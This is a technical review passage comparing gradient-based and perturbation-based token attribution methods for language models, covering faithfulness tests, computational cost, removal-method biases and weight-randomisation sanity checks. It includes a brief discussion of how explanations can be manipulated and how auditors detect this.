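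Other results don't fit this account as well. On the name task in GPT-2, exact patching of single connections gave the highest score in the table, above GIM. Backup heads were first found in this model on this task, so a circuit chosen by single effects can score well despite redundancy. Zhang and Wang also tested five-step curvature estimates on the benchmark. These estimates approximate the same isolated effects that exact patching measures, but on the name task in Qwen-2.5 they scored 1.76, well above the 1.21 for exact patching. Differences between the two evaluations may explain the gap, or the remaining errors in the estimates may have raised the score by chance.

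GIM's weakness on single heads also depends on the measure. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured the median error over all heads instead of the error on the top five, and GIM did better than plain attribution patching (2.6 per cent against 4.4). GIM may improve typical estimates while distorting the largest ones, as halving products would do whenever a patch acts on only one factor.

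A circuit can get a high CPR without behaving like the full model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, but GIM's circuits for Gemma-2 on the name task score 3.54. They favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does because they leave out the connections that work against it. The benchmark's second score measures the distance from the model's actual behaviour, and GIM does only about as well as EAP-IG on it. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR could come from separating helpful connections from harmful ones. This separation helps explain what promotes an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit reproduces the model.

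Leaving out opposing parts can also inflate the effect of a single patch. Suppose a patch changes two independent directions of an internal state by 1 each, and the gradients along them are 3 and −2. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, but patching only the first direction changes it by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

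Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. On a film-review task, patching the learned direction just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input, across six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when only the training objective was changed, to target the effect of replacing the entire input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. A large effect in a real patch is therefore not enough to show that someone has located what the model uses, even though that effect is measured exactly.

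## Gradient attributions of input tokens against removal and replacement

Gradient scores are harder to judge for tokens than for components, because the measured effect of removing a word depends on how one removes it, while patching a component has one measured effect for a given pair of prompts. Among gradient methods, those with modified backward rules usually do best in removal tests. Few studies compare gradient methods directly with perturbation methods, and their results depend on text length and on how the test removes words.

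### How perturbation methods score tokens

The simplest perturbation method removes one token at a time and is called leave-one-out or occlusion. It assigns no importance to a clue that appears twice, so many other methods change several tokens at once.

LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear function that predicts the output from the words that are present:

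$$f(x^{(k)}) \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i^{(k)},$$

where $z_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if copy $k$ keeps word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $w_i$ is the word's score. Copies that keep most of the text count for more in the fit.

SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If words are added one at a time to an empty text, a word's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. The values sum to the difference in output between the full and the empty text, which is the completeness property of integrated gradients (IG). There are usually too many orders to try them all, so a common version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values with a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

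ContextCite (2024) is meant for answers based on a long context, such as a set of documents. It usually scores whole sentences. It removes a random half of them, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random halves. It then converts the probabilities to a logit scale, so that a high-probability answer does not flatten the scores, and fits a linear function. A penalty in the fit sets most coefficients to zero, so the method can work with few runs if only a few sentences matter.

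ReAGent, also from 2024, avoids leaving gaps in the text by replacing a random subset of tokens with plausible words predicted by a second language model. If the original output becomes less probable, the scores of the replaced tokens increase. The method repeats this until the top-ranked tokens are enough to sustain the prediction.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take replacement to its limit by averaging over the entire vocabulary. For a response $r$ and a token at position $i$, their score is

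$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of prompt})\,P(r \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at } i)}.$$

The weights $P(v \mid \text{rest of prompt})$ depend on the words on both sides of the gap. A language model predicts only from left to right, so the weights are computed with Bayes' rule, using the probability of the later words after each candidate $v$.

Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original word and 0.2 with the only alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes both words equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the score is $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If it makes the original word 99 per cent likely, the average is 0.794 and the score is only 0.008. A word that is easy to guess from its context therefore scores close to zero, even though swapping it would cut the probability of the response to a quarter.

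A prompt that gives the same clue three times shows how the methods treat redundancy. Let $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, with every $x$ equal to 1:

| Method | Score of each mention | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Unweighted regression on random removals | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 1 |
| IG from a zero reference | 0.33 | 1 |

The regression gives 0.25 because a mention affects the output only when both others are missing, which happens in a quarter of the random copies. In this example the gradient agrees with leave-one-out, and IG agrees with SHAP. The scores depend on whether a method measures the effect of one change or many, not on whether it uses derivatives.

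### The number of model runs

The table counts the runs needed to explain one output for a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences. The figures for LIME and Kernel SHAP are the default settings of widely used Python packages:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| IG with 500 steps | 500 forward, 500 backward |
| ContextCite with 32 removals | 33 forward, for sentence scores |
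| Leave-one-out | 1,001 forward |
| Kernel SHAP | 4,048 forward |
| LIME | 5,000 forward |
| ReAGent | Varies with the stopping rule |
| Shilpika and colleagues' score | About 50 million forward, for GPT-2's vocabulary |

Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass on a short prompt. At that speed, leave-one-out would take more than a minute without batching, and each pass takes longer on a longer prompt. Reusing stored computations for the tokens before the removed one saves about half the work.

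The gap narrows when each token of a long answer needs its own explanation. A forward pass with one prompt token missing gives new probabilities for all the answer's tokens at once, so leave-one-out still needs only 1,001 runs. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each answer token, so an answer of 100 tokens needs 100 backward passes, and IG with 500 steps would need 50,000.

### Where the two families meet

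SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a continuous version of LIME give the same explanation in expectation, as Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021. The continuous version adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of width $\sigma$ to the input instead of deleting words, and then fits a linear function of the noise to the outputs. Because the noise has mean zero and is independent across inputs, the best coefficients are

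$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The first expression uses only the model's outputs, and the second is SmoothGrad. They are equal because the derivative of the Gaussian density is $-\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ times the density, so integration by parts turns one into the other.

With the same noise and enough samples, methods that use derivatives therefore give the same results as methods that use only outputs. If a gradient method and a perturbation method give different results, either they measure the effects of changes of different sizes or kinds, or at least one of them uses too few samples.

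Regression and SmoothGrad can need very different numbers of samples. In the earlier example of a straight line with a fine ripple, the regression's error at $\sigma = 0.002$ is about half that of SmoothGrad for the same number of samples, because the ripple hardly changes the output but strongly changes the gradient. But that function has only one input, whereas a 1,000-token prompt in GPT-2 small consists of 768,000 numbers. An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as it has coefficients, so it would need at least 768,000 runs here, while a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input number.

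The result doesn't cover LIME as people use it on text, because deleting a word is not a small Gaussian perturbation. Noiser (2025) comes closer to the continuous case. It adds bounded noise to one token's embedding at a time and scores the token by how the output responds. As the noise approaches zero, this response depends only on the gradient, but with larger noise it also depends on the function's curvature.

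IG and SHAP are related in a similar way. IG raises all inputs together along a straight line, while SHAP adds them one at a time in every possible order. They agree on the three mentions above but differ on the earlier example $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, where SHAP gives the backup input some credit and IG gives it none.

### Gradient methods compared with each other

Edin and colleagues scored tokens with five gradient-based methods on seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets. They left out perturbation methods because these required too much computation. The models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the average text length ranged from 78 tokens for tweets to 1,184 for BoolQ.

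As in their ablation study, comprehensiveness is the average fall in output as more and more tokens, from the highest-ranked down, give way to a space. Their version of sufficiency starts from the lowest-ranked token, and lower is better. The table shows both for BoolQ, with comprehensiveness first:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.39 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.60 |
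| IG | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.67 | 0.41 / 0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.15 | not available |
| GIM | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.03 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value at a reference input. AttnLRP and GIM, the two methods with modified backward rules, did best on every model in the table and had similar results across the whole study. On the five models that both methods support, GIM had higher comprehensiveness in 17 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in 4. Most of the differences were a few hundredths.

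IG's results varied far more between models. For Gemma-2 2B, it had the highest comprehensiveness of any method on three of the six datasets. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, its comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.03 on five datasets and 0.40 on the sixth, tweets.

An average near zero is a worse result than it appears, because the last steps of the test replace nearly the whole prompt. The average can stay that low only if the output hardly fell until almost every token had been replaced, or if rises offset the falls. A random ranking would score about the same whichever end of the ranking the replacement started from, but IG on this model scored 0.00 from one end and 0.63 from the other.

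Sufficiency, as Edin and colleagues compute it, is the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking. Reversing IG's ranking would therefore have raised its comprehensiveness on BoolQ to 0.63, close to AttnLRP's 0.67, and on FEVER to 0.67, above AttnLRP's 0.61. So the IG scores for this model contained information about which tokens mattered, but ranked them in nearly the opposite order. The cause is unclear. Anyone who uses IG on a new model should first run a removal test from both ends of the ranking.

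The study used only examples that every model answered correctly. The results may not carry over to wrong answers, which are often the ones people want to explain.

### Gradient methods against perturbation methods

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared LIME with IG, plain gradients and attention weights on the older model BERT. They kept the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much of the original prediction survived, so higher is better here:

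| Dataset | LIME | IG | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.352 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.519 | 0.385 |
| BoolQ | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| MultiRC (questions on paragraphs) | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.103 |

LIME was best on the two datasets with short texts. On IMDB, the plain gradient retained almost three times as much of the prediction as LIME, probably because LIME has to estimate more coefficients from its random copies when a text is long. But this sampling noise cannot explain why IG also did badly on IMDB.

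Basu and Chakraborty also checked how often an explanation beat random sets of tokens of the same size by a statistically significant margin. The rate was 57.4 per cent for gradients on IMDB, 33.2 per cent for attention on IMDB and 11.4 per cent for LIME on SST-2. It was zero everywhere else in the table, so the small differences on BoolQ and MultiRC mean little.

However, the test could hardly give a low but nonzero rate. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 examples, at least 50 of them must have very small p-values before any counts as significant. The rate could therefore be zero even if the explanation beat all 100 random sets on 9 per cent of the examples.

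Shilpika and colleagues included more recent models in their test, which covered six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and seven prompts. They compared their own score with gradient × input, gradient SHAP (which averages gradients between reference inputs and the actual input), LIME, occlusion and ReAGent. They report that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but they show the results only as charts and don't rank gradient methods against perturbation methods. Seven prompts would also be too few to establish such a ranking.

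*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compares several gradient methods with the perturbation method Value Zeroing and introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with the match between queries and keys. Grad-ELLM did well on the paper's comprehensiveness measure, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

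For BERT, You et al. compared the two families directly by correlating gradient-based scores with the effects of removing single tokens. The correlations were moderate at best, so backward rules that do well in deletion tests can still be poor substitutes for leave-one-out.

### The test is also a perturbation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are perturbation measurements. When the test removes only the top-ranked token, comprehensiveness equals that token's leave-one-out score. If leave-one-out and the test remove tokens in the same way, no method can beat leave-one-out at this step, but this shows only that the same measurement gave the same result twice.

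Leave-one-out may lose its advantage when the test removes many tokens. In the example with three mentions, it gives each mention a score of zero, so it would rank all three below any irrelevant word with a tiny positive effect. IG also beat leave-one-out in Hao's deletion test on the counting network.

A gradient method can have a similar advantage. GIM's token scores estimate the effect of replacing each embedding with that of a space, and Edin and colleagues test them by making this replacement. Gradient × input estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, which they never do in the test. Part of GIM's lead over gradient × input could therefore come from the matching reference. This part is probably small, because AttnLRP does about as well as GIM without using the space as a reference.

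In the study by Shilpika and colleagues, the deletion test replaces tokens instead of deleting them. Their own score and ReAGent both rely on replacement, so the test may favor these two over the gradient methods.

Using one kind of removal to compute the scores and another to test them would reduce this bias. But a text with many words missing would still be unlike anything in the model's training data, so if the output falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar form of the text.

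### Rankings that change with the removal method

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of removal method matters. They took the top 20 per cent of tokens in a ranking and changed all the others. One version of the test deleted the other tokens. The second version, retrieval infill, replaced them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, leaving out words on a list of label giveaways. Let $s$ be the model's score for its original prediction. The share of the prediction that the kept tokens $r$ preserve is

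$$\frac{s(r \text{ kept, the rest changed}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}.$$

In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$ of the increase over the empty review. If infill replaces the removed words, the text might read "gorgeous a seductive an", and the share falls to 0.39.

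They then repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, and an uninformative ranking would score about 50 per cent. The random sets matter because removing almost anything from a text can lower the output. In a related test on reasoning steps instead of tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on one task but a win rate of only 19 per cent.

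The main test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. These are some of the win rates for attention weights:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

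For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate was 83.7 with deletion and 83.4 with infill. Attention looks slightly better than the gradient under deletion but far worse under infill, so the ranking of the two methods reverses even though the model and data are the same.

This was the most extreme case. In 14 of the 21 comparisons on the three datasets with shorter texts, the two win rates for attention differed by less than five points. Basu and Chakraborty count a result above 55 as positive evidence, and switching the removal method moved attention across that threshold in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The choice of method usually makes little difference, but nobody can predict when it will make a large one.

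Other details of the test can also reverse a ranking. Replacing GPT-2's tokens with padding instead of deleting them lowered attention's score on SST-2 from 59.8 to 13.4 and the gradient's from 52.8 to 21.6, which put the gradient ahead. The ranking also depended on the prompt's wording. Attention led by 72.7 to 62.0 with one prompt for the same task, but the gradient led by 55.2 to 43.4 with a shorter one. GPT-2 classified only 52 to 59 per cent of the reviews correctly with these two prompts, so its explanations may be unusually unstable.

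Gradients often did worse than random tokens. Under deletion, 18 of 56 win rates for the two methods were below 50, and 14 of those 18 were for gradients. In one example, the gradient for Llama 3.1 8B ranked the word "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and it lost to every random set under both removal methods. But about half of the 18 rates were within five points of 50, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other win rates extend up to 5.5 points either way. Many of these rankings may therefore be uninformative rather than worse than random.

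Infill doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It keeps the text at its normal length, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". The replacement words can also be evidence themselves. In AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, the list of giveaway words contained no topic words. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that topic words made up less than 0.2 per cent of the replacements, so the effect on their results was probably small.

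One recommendation is to report at least two removal methods along with a random baseline, and to treat any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, although two methods can agree because both produce texts that disrupt the model's predictions in the same way.

### Scores that keep more words

Some tests use the scores themselves instead of a ranking. In soft perturbation, each token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the token with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. Soft sufficiency measures how close the model's output distribution stays to the original. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$ and measures how far the distribution moves.

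Huang and Chan point out that a method can do well on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests just by giving high scores. In an extreme case, a method that gives every token a score of 0.9 does well on both, although it does not show which tokens matter. The sufficiency test keeps 90 per cent of the tokens, so the output stays close to the original, and the comprehensiveness test removes 90 per cent, so the output changes a lot.

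Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. It raises all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second scores are the squares of the first, so both methods rank the tokens identically. But the first method keeps half of the tokens on average and the second only 36 per cent. With $\pi = 0.5$, the correction leaves the first set unchanged and takes square roots of the second, which makes the two sets equal. Repeating the test for values of $\pi$ between 0 and 1 shows whether many or few tokens must be kept under each method to preserve the output.

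The correction removes one bias but leaves others. Researchers introduced soft perturbation to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but each random draw still replaces whole embeddings with zeros, which represent no word. Ordinary gradient × input also uses zero as its reference, so the test removes tokens in the way this method assumes.

Huang and Chan run the test both with attention recomputed for the altered text and with attention fixed at its original values. Fixing attention isolates the information each token supplies, but it should favour methods that likewise ignore a token's effect on attention. Recomputing attention is the better guide to what would happen if someone edited the text.

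### Changes that are too small or too strange

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a dilemma in choosing between gradients and word removal. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent. Removing the word tests a change of the right size, but may produce an input the model never learned to handle. The paper therefore considers an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated kind of change and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way.

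Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition. The paper adds that users may be unable to tell whether a model is close enough to linear for gradients to be reliable. That is too pessimistic about the first condition, because users can run a sample of real removals and check how well the gradient predicts their effects. This check doesn't help with the second condition, because inputs with tokens removed may be unlike the model's training data.

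The proposed remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. In the training of Steerling-8B, the paper's diffusion language model, the share of masked tokens in each block of text varies at random between none and all. Training therefore covers both the masking of single words and the larger removals that LIME, ContextCite and comprehensiveness tests rely on.

This meets the second condition well but does not guarantee the first. The paper defines a token's attribution as how much the output falls when the mask replaces that token. It then computes the scores with IG, which in general gives a different quantity, for example when a prompt repeats a clue. Leave-one-out with the mask would give the defined quantity exactly, using one forward pass per token.

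The paper also offers little evidence that the remedy improves token scores. Its four interpretability metrics all concern the human-readable concepts built into the model, and none tests whether the IG scores predict the effects of masking. A direct test would mask single tokens and groups of tokens in Steerling-8B, compare the changes in output with the IG scores, and repeat the comparison on a similar model trained without masks.

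Any loss of performance from the remedy is also hard to isolate. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But it differs from them in its concept module and training data as well as its use of masks.

F-Fidelity (2025) fine-tunes an existing model on texts with missing words to evaluate explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then apply to the fine-tuned model rather than the one in use, and that each dataset requires hours of extra training. The first objection doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because people use the same model that learned from masked texts. It also doesn't apply if developers fine-tune a model this way before release.

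## Whether gradients show what a model has learned

A better calculation can reduce errors from saturation and noise, but other problems remain even if every gradient is exact. The gradient of a single logit can change while all the model's probabilities stay the same, though this cannot happen to the gradient of a difference between two logits. Some explanation methods give nearly the same scores for a trained network and a partly random one. Integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP scores alone cannot guarantee a correct answer about how the output responds to a small change in one feature.

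### Adding the same amount to every logit

The softmax that turns logits into probabilities depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this means for explanations. If someone adds the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit $z_i(x)$, the probabilities do not change:

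$$\frac{e^{z_c+g}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

But the gradient of each logit does:

$$\nabla(z_c+g) = \nabla z_c + \nabla g.$$

Since $g$ can be any smooth function, the new gradient can point in any direction. Suppose that two input values both equal 1, and that the logits are $3x_1$ for "Mary" and $x_1$ for "John". A second model adds $10x_2$ to both logits:

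| Quantity | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "Mary" logit | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
| Fall in the "Mary" logit when $x_2$ is zero | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient of the logit difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Fall in the logit difference when $x_2$ is zero | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that perturbation has the same problem. Removing $x_2$ lowers the "Mary" logit by 10 without affecting any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of in a logit.

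Adding the same $g$ to every logit doesn't change the logit difference, because $g$ cancels out of $(z_a+g)-(z_b+g)$. Probabilities and log-probabilities don't change either, but they saturate when the model is confident. Subtracting the average of all the logits from the target logit also removes $g$, and doesn't require choosing one competitor.

In a language model, each logit is the dot product of the final vector $h$ with a vector $w_i$ for that token, so adding the same vector $u$ to every $w_i$ shifts every logit by $u \cdot h$. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training on them does not remove it, although a penalty on large weights would shrink it.

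Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. To every logit, they added a term that depended only on the top left corner of the network's last feature map. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logit then highlighted that corner, whether the image showed a football or a dog, while maps computed from the probability did not change.

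### What a logit gradient may describe instead

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier also contains an implicit model of the data. One can read its logits as defining a joint probability of input and class,

$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal one. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the usual softmax probabilities. If the classes are equally common, it also gives

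$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x z_i(x).$$

On this reading, a logit gradient shows which changes would make the input more typical of class $i$, which are not necessarily the changes that would distinguish it from other classes. For example, fur makes a picture more typical of both a cat and a dog, so it could raise both logits without helping the classifier choose between them.

To test the idea, they trained three versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The first had an extra training objective that improved its implicit model of the data, the second had an objective that made that model worse, and the third had a penalty on large gradients. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the remaining accuracy. The first and third versions did best, and the second did worst.

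The third version was trained without any objective concerning the data distribution, but a different classifier recognised 80 per cent of the images generated from it, compared with 73 per cent for the first version and 59 per cent for the ordinary network. Smoother gradients could therefore explain the improvement just as well as a better model of the data could.

In a second experiment, gradients from the first and third versions identified which pixels were unimportant to the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on a deletion test because it captures which parts of an image usually matter, even if it comes from a different model.

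### Models altered to mislead

Logit differences no longer protect an explanation if the predictions are allowed to change slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the training loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 1000$, this is the ripple from the earlier straight-line example.

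In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang and colleagues altered language models so that gradient-based explanations became misleading while the predictions stayed almost the same. Lerma and Lucas describe a similar 2019 result by Heo, Joo and Moon for image networks.

These results prove that two models can make nearly the same predictions but have very different gradients, but they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading gradients. The danger is greatest when a model's supplier has a reason to hide what the model relies on, for example in an audit for discrimination. An auditor can compare the gradient scores with the effects of real changes to the input, which would immediately expose the problem in the ripple example.

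Some scores change even when the model's behaviour does not. Lerma and Lucas mention earlier work that adds a constant to the input data. If a model $f = wx$ instead receives the input as $x' = x + c$ and is adjusted to $f = wx' - wc$, its output and gradient stay the same, but gradient × input changes from $wx$ to $w(x+c)$. IG avoids this only if its reference also moves by $c$.

### Randomising the weights

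An explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether saliency maps do this. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

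The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the explanations change. The paper applied it to Inception v3, a large image classifier, and to small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave nearly the same maps however many layers were random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

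The result for gradient × input and IG depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. The maps still showed the outline of the object after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation on Inception v3 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The input itself explains the difference. Gradient × input multiplies by the input value, so a black pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the weights are, and a bright pixel tends to get a large score. Four pixels and two unrelated gradients are enough to show this:

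| Input | First gradient | First score | Second gradient | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both columns of scores rank the pixels identically by absolute size, but in exactly the reverse order when signs are included. Someone who looks only at absolute size would therefore conclude that the two models rely on the same pixels. The effect is probably weaker in text, because a token's embedding is not all zeros, but tokens with long embedding vectors could still get large scores from almost any model.

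*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, the explanations from DeepLIFT and all the tested methods that leave backpropagation unmodified changed when the model's weights were randomized. For integrated gradients (IG) on an Inception model, the rank correlation between the original and new explanations was close to zero once the last layer was randomized. Methods that remove features also pass this randomization test, according to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), which tested four networks, from a small one for wine quality to ResNet-50.

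In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) called SplitLRP barely responded when the last three layers of VGG16 became random. The rank correlation was about 1.00. Together, the studies give this picture:

| Method | Response to random weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Maps change |
| Gradient × input, IG | Signs change, absolute sizes change much less |
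| DeepLIFT | Maps change |
| Feature removal | Scores change |
| Guided backpropagation | Little change on standard image tasks |
| SplitLRP | Little change with three random layers |

All of these results come from image or tabular models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a vision Transformer and found low similarity between the maps before and after, but it tested that model's own saliency maps. No one seems to have published the same test for gradient-based token scores on a large language model, using either plain gradients or the modified backward rules that do well in removal tests.

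### What passing or failing means

A method that works as it should can still fail the test because of the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. Even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so the map can look the same before and after training.

Researchers designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network and only the espresso for a trained one. On another task, detecting whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, its maps also changed with training. The evidence is mainly example images, but it is enough to show that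 guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two maps are. For two maps $A$ and $B$ it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test counts this as a near-perfect result. A method that returned random numbers would pass. Plain gradients may owe part of their good results to being noisy.

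Binder and colleagues' second objection is that even a faithful method should give partly similar maps before and after the upper layers are randomised. The network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its weights, and $g$ is the upper part, whose weights are randomised. If $\phi$ does not respond to some input, neither can $f$, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful method must give that input a low score in both maps. This applies directly to the SplitLRP result, since all the lower layers of VGG16 kept their trained weights.

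Skip connections strengthen the objection. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the output of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, because the connections carried much of the signal past the randomised layer. It was therefore correct for an explanation to stay similar to the original. Transformers also add each layer's output to a running total, so randomising one layer of a language model would be a weak test for the same reason.

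Binder and colleagues also found that the weight-randomization test can rank methods differently from occlusion. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the test, but their scores matched the effects of blurring parts of an image better than scores from plain gradients, gradient × input or IG did.

Sarpong and Commey describe randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. That is right when all the weights are random and the task should lead trained and untrained models to rely on different inputs. When only some of the weights are randomised, passing the check is not necessary. A more informative test would also measure how much the model's output changed and check whether the explanation changed in proportion.

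### Features that are known to matter

Researchers can avoid random networks by designing data in which they know the informative part of each input. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used images with a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, and varied the digit's position from image to image. Gradients singled out the half with the digit in robustly trained models, which are exposed during training to small input changes chosen to mislead them, but not in ordinary models.

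An accurate gradient can fail to show which input determined a model's output. Suppose a signal of 1 or −1 appears in one of two positions, with zero in the other, and the model computes $f = x_1 + x_2$. The sign of $f$ always gives the right class. At $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, which is equally large for the position with the signal and the empty one. The gradient for the empty position is correct because a signal there would have affected the output, even though the zero contributed nothing.

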